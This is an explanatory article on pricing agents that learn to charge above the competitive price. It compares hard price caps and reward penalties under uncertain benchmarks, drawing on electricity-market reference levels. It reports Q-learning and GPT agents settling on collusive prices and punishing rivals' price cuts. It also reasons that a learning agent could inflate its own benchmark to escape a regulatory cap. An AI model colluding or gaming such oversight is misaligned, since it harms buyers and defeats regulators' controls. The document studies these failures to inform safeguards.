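# Hard price caps and soft reward penalties for pricing agents when the competitive price is uncertain

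## Pricing agents, competitive prices and the rules compared

Algorithmic pricing, in which software sets a product's price, is common in online retail. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms were setting the prices of roughly a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. Some of this software follows fixed instructions, such as undercutting the cheapest rival by a cent. A learning agent instead tries prices, observes the profit and moves toward the prices that earned more. When several sellers use learning agents, prices can drift above the competitive level, even though nobody told the agents to cooperate and they cannot communicate.

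The competitive price here is the one-shot Nash price, which firms would charge if each maximised its own profit in a single round, without coordination. One remedy for the drift is to tie the agent to an estimate of that price, the benchmark B. Whoever runs the rule (a regulator, an online marketplace or the seller itself) can forbid prices above B, or allow them but reduce the agent's reward for charging them. Data on costs and demand are often incomplete, so B can be too high or too low, and the harm from the same error depends on the rule.

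### How a pricing agent learns

The vocabulary for pricing agents comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The agent's action is the price it sets for the next period. Its reward, normally the period's profit, is the number it tries to maximize over time. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next price from what it has observed, such as both sellers' last prices. Exploration means trying a price that does not currently look best. The agent needs to explore because a seller usually learns only the profit from the price it charged.

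Q-learning, the method in the best-known experiments, keeps all this in a table. Each row stands for a situation, each column for a price, and each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After every period the algorithm updates the one cell it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + δ × best value in the next row)

The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and the discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts. The agent charges the price with the highest value in its current row, but with some probability it picks one at random. A penalty changes the reward in this formula, while a ban on high prices removes columns from the table, so the agent never learns what those prices would have earned.

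High prices can survive because the agent values long-run profit. In a single round, a seller gains by undercutting a high-priced rival. Over many rounds, the rival can respond with its own cut, and an agent that remembers past prices can learn that undercutting is unprofitable in the long run. In the theory of repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain prices anywhere from the competitive to the monopoly level, but the theory does not predict which price two learners will reach. Agents can also keep prices high because they explored too little to discover that a cut would be profitable. Researchers still dispute which learners settle on high prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, mostly moved toward the competitive price.

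### The standard test market

Many of the simulations share one small market, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, brought into this literature. Two firms sell similar products at a cost of 1 per unit and set their prices simultaneously in every period. A logit formula, a standard way of modelling choice among similar goods, divides the buyers:

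q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Here q₁ is the share of potential buyers who choose firm 1, and p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The 2 is the quality of each product. The 1 at the end of the bracket stands for buying from neither firm. The 0.25 measures how different the products are. If it were smaller, more buyers would switch over the same price gap. Firm 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

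Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives the two reference prices step by step. A firm that raises its price slightly earns more from each buyer who stays and loses the buyers who leave. The gain and the loss balance when

p = 1 + 0.25 ÷ (1 − q)

When both firms charge the same price, the solution is a competitive price of about 1.473, and each firm sells to 47 percent of potential buyers. This price is well above the cost of 1 because the products differ, so a firm can charge a little more than its rival and keep some of its customers. A single owner of both products would not lose a buyer who switches between them, so the condition becomes p = 1 + 0.25 ÷ (1 − 2q), and the price rises to about 1.925, the joint-monopoly price.

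Per 100 potential buyers, each firm earns 22.29 at the competitive price and 33.75 at the joint-monopoly price of 1.925. The higher price would not last in a single round, because each firm could earn more by undercutting the other. If one firm stays at 1.925 while the other cuts to about 1.66, the formulas give a profit of about 41 to the firm that cuts and about 20 to the other.

The reference prices also depend on the number of firms. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, computes a competitive price of 1.33 and a joint-monopoly price of 2.05 for the same market with four sellers. Using the two-firm formula in that market would overestimate the competitive price by 0.14, even with perfect knowledge of costs and tastes.

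### What the agents charge

Calvano and colleagues gave two Q-learning agents a memory of one period and a choice of 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the joint-monopoly price. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting of the learning rate and of the speed at which exploration fades. A session ended when neither agent's policy had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured profit gain on a scale where 0 percent is the competitive profit and 100 percent is the joint-monopoly profit. The average gain was between 70 and 90 percent across the settings, and about 85 percent in the setting they studied most closely. It fell to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

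High prices alone could mean that the agents had failed to learn. Earlier simulations had found high prices even among agents with no memory, which cannot punish a rival's price cut. Calvano and colleagues therefore took agents that had finished learning, forced one of them to cut its price for one period, and watched the other. Where both had settled at 1.78, the rival cut its own price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. In most cases prices were back at their old level after five to seven periods. The agent forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95 percent of cases. Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that make punishment work. Agents with no memory of past prices earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid would explain. When δ fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16 percent, and the grid alone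 could account for 12 percentage points of that.

The weak point is that learning is slow, taking 850,000 periods on average at the midpoint of the settings. A seller that changed its price every ten minutes would need about 16 years, although prices began to rise much earlier.

Language models can set prices without a long training run. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same two-firm market. Each period, each agent received a written goal (maximise long-run profit), its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, the prices and its own sales over the last 100 periods, and the notes it had written to itself the period before. The prompt did not give the demand formula, suggest cooperating or reveal that the rival was also a program. One version of the goal repeated that the agent should not undermine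 profitability, while the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Each version had 21 runs of 300 periods, with prices averaged over the last 50.

Prices ended above the competitive price of 1.473 with both versions of the prompt. They averaged 1.689 with the version that mentioned undercutting and were substantially higher with the one that stressed profitability, in some runs exceeding the joint-monopoly price. To find out why, Fish and colleagues restarted runs from an early period, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, so fear of a price war was at least part of the cause. In February 2026 they repeated the profitability version with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79, still far above the competitive price.

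All of this evidence comes from simulations. Field evidence is harder to interpret because firms seldom disclose what their software does. The best-known case is German petrol retailing. The 2025 review by Bichler and colleagues reports that margins in local two-station markets rose 28 percent after both stations adopted pricing software.

Changing a language model's instructions is the obvious first remedy, but the results are discouraging. Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer early profit to late profit, which in theory should make price cuts more tempting, but the average price was 1.685 instead of 1.689. Garra ran a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in the same market with the goal that stresses profitability. Warning the agent in the prompt that a regulator was watching lowered the average price from 1.730 to 1.582. Reducing the profit shown to the agent, by an amount that grew with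 persistent overcharging, lowered it to 1.508, even though the agent was not told about the deduction. With seven runs per condition and one model, the exact sizes of these effects mean little, but their order is at least a reason to look at rules that act on the agent's choices or its reward.

### The rules

Every rule has a threshold T, the price at which it starts to apply. In the simplest case, T equals the benchmark B. The agent's profit at price p is π(p), and the penalty weight λ sets how strongly a penalty counts against profit.

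A hard cap makes prices above the threshold impossible for the agent to choose. It maximises π(p) over the prices that remain:

p ≤ T

Fish and colleagues note that many commercial repricing tools already have a field for a maximum price. Setting that maximum to an estimate of the competitive price is unusual.

A linear penalty leaves every price available and deducts an amount proportional to the excess over the benchmark:

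reward = π(p) − λ × max(0, p − B)

A convex penalty grows faster than the excess. The usual choice is the square:

reward = π(p) − λ × max(0, p − B)²

A fixed fine F is the same however large the excess:

reward = π(p) − F if p > T, and π(p) otherwise

A tolerance band is a margin m above the benchmark within which no rule applies. It moves the threshold and can go with any of the other rules:

T = B + m

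A linear penalty with a band, for example, deducts λ × max(0, p − B − m).

The table compares the deductions for one choice of strengths. The linear penalty has λ = 4, the convex penalty has λ = 20 and the fine is 0.80, so all three deduct 0.80 when the price is 0.20 above the benchmark. The last column adds a band of 0.10 to the linear penalty.

| Price above B | Hard cap | Linear | Convex | Fixed fine | Linear with band |
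|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | impossible | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.10 | impossible | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.20 | impossible | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | impossible | 1.60 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

When the deduction is plotted against price, all five curves are flat at zero up to the threshold. There the hard cap becomes a vertical line, and the linear penalty starts to rise at a constant slope. The convex penalty rises so gently at first that the first cent above the threshold adds almost no deduction, then it steepens. The fixed fine jumps once and stays level. Adding a tolerance band shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. The weights of the linear and convex penalties are not directly comparable, because one multiplies a price difference and the other multiplies its square. A weight of 4 on the square would have deducted only 0.16 at an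 excess of 0.20.

The shape of a penalty also matters in antitrust theory. Garra draws on a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a cartel sets prices while facing some chance of detection. In that model, fixed fines alone don't change the cartel's long-run price, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it.

### A worked example

One numerical example is enough to put all the rules on the same footing. Suppose the agent's profit at price p is

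π(p) = K − 5 × (p − 1.90)²

where K is a constant that plays no part in the comparison. Profit peaks at 1.90. That is the preferred price, the one the agent would settle on if no rule applied, and it lies close to the joint-monopoly price of the logit market. The true competitive price is 1.50. The benchmark may be 1.30, 1.50 or 1.70, which makes the benchmark error (the benchmark minus the true competitive price) −0.20, zero or +0.20.

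| Benchmark | Benchmark error | Profit lost at B compared with 1.90 | Slope of profit at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | −0.20 | 1.80 | 6 |
| 1.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 1.70 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 2 |

The slope is the extra profit per unit of price. A one-cent rise adds about 0.04 to profit at a price of 1.50 and about 0.06 at 1.30. The lower the benchmark, the more the agent gains from each cent above it, so a penalty has to take away more to hold the price there.

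The example assumes that the rival's behaviour is fixed. The curve shows what the agent earns over time by keeping its price at p while the rival keeps responding as before, which is why the peak can be at 1.90 when the competitive price is 1.50. If the same rule also bound the rival, the rival's price would fall, and the agent's best price would normally fall with it. In the logit market, the agent's best single-round reply falls from about 1.66 to 1.473 when the rival's price falls from 1.925 to 1.473. So the example probably overstates the pull toward high prices when both sellers face the rule. It also assumes that the agent finds the best price available to it, which a learner that explores too little may not do.

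## Estimating the competitive price and how the estimate goes wrong

In the simulated market, the competitive price can be calculated from known costs and a known demand formula. For a real product, whoever sets the benchmark has to estimate that price from the costs, sales and prices they can observe. The four common methods need different data, and some tend to overestimate the price.

### Four ways to build a benchmark

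The simplest benchmark is the seller's unit cost plus an estimate of the margin that competition would allow. In the two-firm logit market, a unit costs 1 and the competitive margin is 0.473, so a benchmark equal to cost alone would be far too low. Taking the margin from the industry's accounts makes the benchmark too high if the industry already overcharges. The cost figures usually come from the seller, who gains by overstating them, and this also pushes the benchmark up.

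A more ambitious approach is to estimate demand from sales data and then solve for the one-shot Nash price. The analyst needs to know costs and the number of sellers, and needs enough past price changes to see how many buyers leave when a price rises. The estimated price can be too low or too high. In the logit market, the true product-difference parameter is 0.25 and the competitive price is 1.473. An analyst who puts the parameter at 0.20 gets a price of 1.39, and one who puts it at 0.30 gets 1.55.

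Without cost data, the analyst can use the same equations to infer cost from price, but this works only if the sellers are competing. Suppose two agents charge the joint-monopoly price of 1.925. An analyst who assumes they are competing would infer a unit cost of about 1.53 instead of the true value of 1. Solving for the competitive price with that cost gives 1.925 again, so the benchmark equals whatever price the agents were charging.

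Past prices are the easiest data to get. The benchmark is the average price the seller charged in periods judged to have been competitive, such as the months before the sellers adopted pricing agents. This method needs no cost or demand data, but the benchmark is too high if some of those periods were not competitive. It also lags when costs rise or fall.

The last method uses the average price of sellers with similar costs, products and customers as the benchmark. This benchmark is too low for a seller with unusually high costs and too high for one with unusually low costs. If the whole group overcharges, the benchmark is too high for nearly every seller.

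### Reference levels in electricity markets

Electricity markets are one of the few places where these errors can be measured, because several US market operators compute a benchmark for each generating unit. In a wholesale auction, the owner of each unit offers amounts of power at stated prices. The operator accepts the cheapest offers until supply meets demand, and the most expensive accepted offer normally sets the price for all accepted offers. The operator uses its benchmark, called the reference level, to help find and replace suspiciously high offers.

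A reference level is an estimate of a unit's marginal cost, the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour (MWh). Marginal cost equals the one-shot Nash price only if the seller is too small to influence the market price. A large generator's one-shot Nash price would include some margin above that cost. The electricity evidence therefore shows how well an operator can estimate costs from market data, but a benchmark for pricing agents would also need an accurate estimate of the margin.

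The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's grid and wholesale power market, starts from each generating unit's past offers. Under NYISO's *Criteria for Imposing Mitigation Measures*, a unit's reference level is the lower of the mean and the median of its accepted offers over the most recent 90 days. The calculation includes only offers from competitive periods on working days, in the hours beginning at 6 a.m. through 9 p.m. NYISO leaves out offers below $15 per MWh and adjusts the rest for changes in fuel prices.

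Using the lower of the mean and the median gives some protection against extreme offers. If a unit had nine accepted offers at $40 and one at $140, the mean would be $50, but the median, and therefore the reference level, would be $40.

When a unit has too few accepted offers, NYISO uses the market price at the unit's location, averaged over the lowest-priced half of the hours in which the unit ran. If that fails, it consults the owner about costs. If that also fails, it makes its own cost estimate or averages the competitive offers of similar units.

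New England and the Midcontinent operator, whose grid covers part of the central United States, also look back 90 days. But the operators do not agree on what counts as competitive, according to *Redesigning Automated Market Power Mitigation in Electricity Markets* (Adelowo and Bohland, 2022). New England counts any hour in which the auction selected the unit on price. The Midcontinent operator counts hours without congestion on the transmission lines. The New York tariff uses the word "competitive" without defining it.

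### How large the errors are

Adelowo and Bohland applied the New York method to the joint electricity market of Spain and Portugal, which had no such procedure. They computed reference levels for 89 coal and gas plants in the week of December 4–10, 2017, from offers going back to early September.

To measure the errors, they calculated each plant's true cost from engineering data. They divided the day's coal or gas price by the plant's efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that it turns into electricity. At the average gas price of €21.90 per MWh of fuel, a plant with an efficiency of 50 percent spends about €44 on fuel for each MWh of electricity. They then added the cost of carbon permits, operation and maintenance (€2.52 per MWh for coal, €3.18 for gas) and national taxes. The total averages about €51 per MWh over the whole sample.

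This "true" cost is still an estimate. Where Adelowo and Bohland had no efficiency figure for a plant, they used the average for plants of the same age. They also left out the cost of starting a plant, because they could not tell how much of an offer it explained.

They compared the New York method with three alternatives. The best-response method assumes that each firm's offers maximise its profit and works out what cost would make them do so. A firm gains from a higher market price only on the power that it has not already sold at a fixed price, which leads to

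cost = offer − (quantity sold − quantity already contracted) ÷ quantity lost per €1 rise in price

Suppose a firm offers power at €60 and sells 1,000 MWh, with 600 MWh already under contract. If each €1 price increase would cut its sales by 40 MWh, the inferred cost is 60 − 400 ÷ 40 = €50. If the firm had instead contracted to deliver 1,400 MWh, it would have to buy the missing 400 MWh and would want a low price. The formula would then give a cost of €70, above the firm's offer.

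The start-up method adds a filter to the New York method to exclude offers that are high only because the owner wants to recover the cost of switching the plant on. Owners of plants that are already running usually offer a first slice of output very cheaply to make sure the plant stays on, so Adelowo and Bohland kept only the hours in which a plant had at least one offer below €30.

The clustering method keeps this filter and also pools offers from similar plants. An algorithm sorted the plants by efficiency and size into four groups: large coal, small coal, large gas and small gas. Each group had one calculation based on the offers of all its plants.

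The table gives errors in euros per MWh. The first column of figures does not show whether a reference level was too high or too low. In the other columns, a positive error means the reference level was above true cost.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Mean error | Median error | Largest overestimate | Plants covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 11.53 | +6.11 | −0.59 | 67.76 | 82 |
| Best response | 8.92 | +2.71 | +0.59 | 36.76 | 85 |
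| Start-up | 7.27 | +0.39 | −3.18 | 61.57 | 72 |
| Clustering | 2.77 | −1.57 | −1.99 | 5.91 | 89 |

An error of €11.53 is more than a fifth of the average cost, and an error of €2.77 is about 5 percent of it. On a competitive price of 1.50, the same percentage errors would be about 0.34 and 0.08.

The New York method's mean error is well above zero, but its median error is slightly below zero. The reference level was about right or a little low for the typical plant but far too high for a minority. Adelowo and Bohland attribute such outliers mostly to sparse data or market power. If market power is the cause, the reference level is least restrictive for the sellers that most need restraining.

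A benchmark based on past offers can also be too low. Coal plants often offered power below cost, probably because their owners had contracts to deliver more than they were selling in the auction. This explains why the clustering method's estimates were slightly low on average.

The exact figures should be read with some caution because they cover only one week in one market. The start-up method's improvement is also measured on a partly different set of plants, since the method could not produce a reference level for 17 of the 89. The clustering method probably looks somewhat better than it is, because filling in missing efficiencies with averages makes the plants within a group appear more alike in cost than they are. But that alone is unlikely to explain an error a quarter the size of the New York method's.

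### Random error, lag and inflated data

Random error is the easiest problem to fix because it shrinks with more data. If single prices scatter around the competitive price with a standard deviation of 0.20, the average of 25 independent prices has a standard deviation of 0.04. A seller's prices on consecutive days are rarely independent, so averaging them reduces the error by less.

In the Iberian data, the New York method's errors had a standard deviation of €17.33 across plants, nearly three times the mean error. Some of that variation may not be random, but one week of data is not enough to tell whether the plants with reference levels that were too high would have had the same problem the next week. If they would, more data from those plants would not help.

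Lag appears when costs change. Suppose a cost shock raises the competitive price overnight from 1.50 to 1.80, sellers follow at once, and the benchmark is a plain average of the last 90 days. After 30 days, a third of the prices in the average are new, so the benchmark is 1.60 and the benchmark error is −0.20. The error disappears only after 90 days. When costs fall, the same delay leaves the benchmark too high. A shorter window reduces the lag but increases random error.

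This assumes that sellers can charge 1.80 in the meantime, which a hard cap set exactly at the benchmark prevents. No new price above the benchmark can enter the average, so the benchmark can fall but never rise, and the lag becomes permanent.

Electricity operators reduce lag by adjusting old offers for fuel prices. The New York operator does not specify exactly how, so Adelowo and Bohland devised their own method. For each old offer, they calculated the efficiency that would have justified it at that day's fuel and carbon prices, then recalculated the offer with the same efficiency at current prices.

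If an offer of €53 was made when fuel and carbon together cost €25 per MWh of fuel and other costs were €3 per MWh of electricity, the implied efficiency is 25 ÷ (53 − 3) = 0.50. If fuel and carbon then rise to €30, the adjusted offer is 30 ÷ 0.50 + 3 = €63.

The adjustment removes the lag but leaves any overcharge in place. If the plant's real efficiency was 0.55, its cost was about €48.50 when it made the offer and would be about €57.50 now. The overcharge in the data would then have grown from about €4.50 to about €5.50.

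Sellers often know their fuel costs before the operator does, so operators let them report changes, which makes false reports possible. If NYISO finds that an owner's fuel data were inaccurate in the owner's favour, it stops using that owner's submissions for the unit for 30 days, then for 60 and 120 days after repeat offences. A training document from PJM (2019), which operates a neighbouring market, describes a similar rule in New England. A seller there that submits its own fuel price gets a reference level based on costs, but it can lose that option for two months if it fails to document the price within five business days.

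Inflated prices in the data are harder to deal with. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, two agents settled at a price of 1.78, which is 0.31 above the competitive price. A benchmark built from their prices would be too high by the same amount and would not restrain them at all. Collecting more of the same prices would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Correcting the estimate requires other information, such as cost data or prices from before the agents were introduced. Electricity operators can see when transmission congestion shields a plant from competitors, but operators of online marketplaces have no equally clear sign that a period was competitive.

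### How sellers can raise their own benchmark

A seller who knows how the benchmark works can inflate it. If the benchmark depends on reported costs, the owner of a power plant can exaggerate fuel use or maintenance. If it depends on past offers, the owner can raise them a little when the operator is not screening. Once the operator accepts those offers, they enter the average and raise the reference level used when screening is on. Economists call this reference creep.

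Creep works only if buyers accept the higher offers. A plant with many rivals would lose the sale, and the rejected offer would not count toward its reference level. Shawhan, Messer and colleagues (2011), in *An experimental test of automatic mitigation of wholesale electricity prices*, tested this in a laboratory market with human participants. Their rule compared each offer with the recent average of the same unit's accepted offers from uncongested periods. It replaced an offer that exceeded this average by more than one set margin and raised the market price by more than another.

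The rule kept prices close to marginal cost when sellers had little market power in the uncongested periods, but when they had a lot, they gradually raised prices well above cost despite the rule. Giberson, in *An Experimental Test of Automated Market Power Mitigation Finds the Procedures Work*, read this mainly as a success, which is fair if the uncongested periods are competitive. For pricing agents that overcharge all the time, the relevant result is the one where sellers had a lot of market power.

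An earlier experiment, reported in *An experimental analysis of the effects of automated mitigation procedures on investment* (Kiesling and Wilson, 2007), had more discouraging results. Participants successfully manipulated the price that triggered the mitigation procedure, and long-run prices were no lower than in markets without it. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because participants in the earlier one could also invest in new capacity, and this investment affected long-run prices more than anything else.

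It is unclear whether real generators do the same. Fusar Bassini, Adelowo and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic bid response under automated market power mitigation in electricity markets*, note that nobody had tested the laboratory findings on field data. They examine whether generators lower their offers when screening is on, not whether generators inflate their reference levels beforehand. Outsiders also have trouble checking this. Each generator knows its own reference level, but operators keep the levels confidential, so Fusar Bassini and colleagues had to reconstruct them from past offers.

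A Q-learning agent might discover creep by trial and error, without knowing how the benchmark works. The update formula credits today's price with the best value available in the next situation, and a higher benchmark makes more profitable prices available there. An agent that observes the current benchmark and puts enough weight on future profit could therefore learn to push the benchmark up. This is an inference from the formula, since both laboratory experiments used people.

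### How fast the benchmark can climb

A short calculation shows how quickly a tolerance band can defeat itself. Suppose the benchmark starts at the true competitive price of 1.50, with a band of 10 percent. At each update, the new price gets a quarter of the weight and the old benchmark gets the rest:

new B = 0.75 × old B + 0.25 × price

An agent at the top of the band charges 1.10 × B. Putting that into the formula gives

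new B = 0.75 × B + 0.25 × 1.10 × B = 1.025 × B

The benchmark grows by 2.5 percent per update, although the agent never exceeds the threshold.

| Updates | Benchmark | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.500 | 1.650 |
| 1 | 1.538 | 1.691 |
| 2 | 1.576 | 1.734 |
| 3 | 1.615 | 1.777 |
| 4 | 1.656 | 1.821 |
| 5 | 1.697 | 1.867 |
| 6 | 1.740 | 1.913 |

After six updates, the threshold has passed 1.90, the agent's preferred price, so the rule no longer restrains the agent. The agent can then stay at 1.90 while the benchmark keeps rising toward that price, even though the competitive price has been 1.50 throughout.

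The growth rate is the width of the band multiplied by the weight on new prices. Narrowing the band from 10 percent to 5 percent lengthens the process from six updates to 16. Keeping the band at 10 percent but reducing the weight on new prices to 5 percent lengthens it to 29 updates.

Slower updating also hurts a seller whose costs have really gone up. Suppose the competitive price jumps from 1.50 to 1.80. With a 25 percent weight on new prices and a 10 percent band, a seller at the top of the band can charge 1.80 after four updates. With a 5 percent weight, it needs 18 updates. Prices alone do not distinguish this seller from one that is inflating its benchmark, because both charge the most they can without a penalty.

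### Pooling similar sellers

Pooling was the most accurate method in the Iberian test, and it should also make creep harder. Adelowo and Bohland (2023), in *It's in the Data*, give two reasons. A plant whose offers were far above those of similar plants would stand out, and the plants in a large group belong to several firms, which would have to coordinate to move the average.

Against a single offender, the arithmetic supports them. Suppose five sellers share a benchmark, with the same 10 percent band and quarter weight as before. Four always charge the competitive price of 1.50 and one always charges the most the band allows. The average new price is then

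0.8 × 1.50 + 0.2 × 1.10 × B

The benchmark stops rising when it equals this average, at about 1.54. The threshold levels off at 1.69, well short of 1.90.

The protection weakens as more sellers price at the top of the band. If two of the five do so, the threshold levels off at about 1.77. If three do, it passes 1.90 after 23 updates. If all five do, the average new price is 1.10 × B, the benchmark again grows by 2.5 percent per update, and the rule stops working after six updates, as it did for one seller alone. Leaving each seller's own prices out of its benchmark would not help in that case, because the other sellers' prices are just as high.

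In this example, pooling fails in the long run once about 57 percent of the pooled prices come from sellers at the top of the band. The number of firms needed to reach that share depends on who owns the products. In the Iberian sample, one firm produced 43 percent of the coal power and another 27 percent. If their offers entered the pool in proportion to output, those two firms together could make pooling fail.

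The need to coordinate also protects less against learning agents than against people, because agents can reach high prices without communicating. Having more firms helps somewhat, but even with four, the agents in Calvano and colleagues' study earned profits well above the competitive level. A benchmark based on such sellers would be too high from the start.

A more robust benchmark would use inputs that sellers' prices cannot affect. The New York tariff partly achieves this by letting the operator discard offers that would pull a reference level far from marginal cost. But the operator needs an independent estimate of marginal cost to do so, and operators probably turned to past offers because such estimates are hard to get.

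## Hard caps on the price an agent may choose

When a hard cap holds the price down, any error in the benchmark becomes an error in the price. The cap also affects what the agent learns, and the effect depends on how the designer enforces the cap in code.

### Three ways to build in a cap

The simplest way is to delete the forbidden prices from the agent's list of actions, which programmers call masking. In a Q-table, this means leaving out the columns above the cap. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO have no table. A neural network gives each price i a score zᵢ, and the agent draws its next price with

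probability of price i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (sum of e^(z) over all prices)

Training raises the scores of prices that earned more than expected and lowers the scores of the others. The program masks each price above the cap by replacing its score with a huge negative number before converting the scores into probabilities, so the price's probability becomes zero. If 1.40, 1.60 and 1.80 have equal scores, each has a probability of one third. A cap of 1.60 changes these probabilities to one half, one half and zero.

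When a cap masks a price, training produces no gradient for that price's score. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) derives this result for an agent that schedules factory work. The agent wastes no experience on forbidden prices, but it will have learned nothing about them if the cap later rises.

A designer could instead let the agent pick a forbidden price, then refuse it and subtract a penalty from the reward. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) used a game to compare such penalties with masking, which removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices. Masking kept working as the number of forbidden actions grew, while agents trained with penalties sometimes struggled to earn any reward.

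*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) identifies another problem with leaving out the mask. Training the agent to avoid an action where it is forbidden also makes the agent less likely to choose it where it is allowed, because the network uses the same internal features in both. Neither result comes from pricing, but the problem could easily arise there because benchmarks move. An agent penalized for choosing 1.70 under a cap of 1.60 might still avoid 1.70 after the cap has risen to 1.80.

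Masking needs a list of separate prices. An agent that can choose any price usually draws a proposal from a bell curve, which has no upper limit, and the program then clips it:

price charged = min(proposal, T)

*Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) justifies clipping in the usual way, by treating the clip as part of the environment. If a policy is the best one for a market that clips the agent's proposed prices, its clipped version is the best policy under the cap. Clipping therefore does not change what the agent should do, but it can make the right price harder to find.

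With a cap of 1.60, proposals of 1.70 and 2.10 both become 1.60. Buyers see the same price and the profit is the same, so the agent cannot tell which proposal was better. If its proposals are normally distributed with a mean of 1.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, about 84 percent of them are above the cap, and the agent charges 1.60 each time.

This does no harm while the cap is the most profitable price available. It becomes a problem when a lower price would earn more, for example because a rival has just cut its own. Suppose the cap is 1.80 and the agent's proposals average 2.10, again with a standard deviation of 0.10. Only about one proposal in 740 falls below the cap, so the agent rarely learns what a lower price would earn. A clipped agent can therefore stay at the cap because it has stopped exploring, without coordinating with its rival.

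Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (2021) describes the effect as bias, which could lead the agent to the wrong price however long it trains. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, treat it as noise, which only slows learning. Viewing the clip as part of the environment supports Fujita and Maeda, as long as the program updates the agent using its original proposal. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) reports that some programs use the clipped price instead. Fujita and Maeda's method treats all proposals beyond the limit as a single event. They proved that this reduces the noise without adding bias, and agents trained this way generally learned better in their control tasks.

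The third way to build in a cap is to map the network's output smoothly into the allowed range. If x is the output and L is the lowest allowed price, one such mapping is

price = L + (T − L) ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Every value of x now gives a different price, and none exceeds T. With L = 1 and T = 1.60, x = 0 gives a price of 1.30 and x = 2 gives about 1.53. The agent could also draw its price from a distribution that covers only the allowed range, which is the remedy in the 2021 paper on the Beta distribution.

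*A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (Xu, Jing and Pan, 2026) tested a smooth mapping on learning agents in a simulated electricity market with a price cap. Each agent offered its power in several steps, with prices that could not fall from one step to the next. With the mapping, a single agent's profit ended 3.26 percent short of the theoretical optimum. The gap was significantly larger with clipping and with projection, which moves a forbidden offer to the nearest allowed one. For a single price, projection and clipping are the same. An agent that sets one price has a much easier task than these agents, so it would probably gain less from the mapping.

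With a smooth mapping, the price responds less to x near the cap. In the formula above, a small change in x moves the price about 15 times as much at 1.30 as at 1.59. An agent whose best price is the cap therefore gets close quickly and then slows down. Its price also changes when the cap does, before the agent has learned anything about the new cap. An output that gives 1.54 under a cap of 1.60 gives 1.72 as soon as the cap rises to 1.80.

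### What price the agent ends up charging

However the designer builds the cap, an agent that learns well should reach the same price. In the worked example, profit rises all the way up to the preferred price of 1.90. If the cap is lower than that, the best remaining price is the cap itself. If it is higher, the agent can still charge 1.90. So

price = min(preferred price, T)

A cap is binding when it is below the preferred price. With the threshold set at the benchmark, T = B, and B equals the competitive price plus the benchmark error. Under a binding cap, then,

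price = competitive price + benchmark error

Under a hard cap, raising the benchmark by 0.10 raises the price by 0.10. A designer can adjust a penalty's weight to soften the effect of a bad benchmark, but a hard cap has no such setting.

The formula assumes that profit has a single peak. A seller with both loyal customers and bargain hunters may have one profitable price for each group. If a cap rules out the higher price, the seller may drop to the lower one and end up well under the cap.

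A cap above the agent's preferred price does not lower the price it charges. With a benchmark of 2.00, the agent charges its preferred 1.90 and the overcharge of 0.40 remains, as it would with any higher benchmark. The cap still keeps the agent from trying very high prices during training, and it might give several agents a target for coordination.

**A cap between the competitive and preferred prices.** A cap at a benchmark of 1.70 lowers the price from 1.90 to 1.70. This removes half of the overcharge, but the firms keep about 71 percent of the extra profit because profit changes little near its peak. If both firms in the logit market charge 1.70, each earns 30.42 per 100 potential buyers, compared with 33.75 at the joint-monopoly price and 22.29 at the competitive price.

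A cap mistakenly set below the competitive price benefits buyers in the short run. If both logit firms have to charge 1.30, about 97 of 100 potential buyers purchase something, compared with 94 at the competitive price. Each firm's profit before fixed costs, such as rent, falls from 22.29 to 14.56. If fixed costs are 18, a firm would earn 4.29 at the competitive price but loses 3.44 under the cap. It will eventually leave the market, even though the price still covers the cost of each unit it sells.

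A seller can also respond by cutting quality. Suppose one of the two firms can save 0.09 per unit by making its product worth 0.10 less to buyers. Without a cap, this would lower its profit, because it would have to cut its price by more than the saving to keep its buyers. Under the cap of 1.30, with the rival's product unchanged, the firm's profit rises from 14.56 to 15.10. It loses some buyers, but it earned only 0.30 on each, compared with 0.473 at the competitive price. Buyers would pay less for a worse product, and price data alone would not show the drop in quality.

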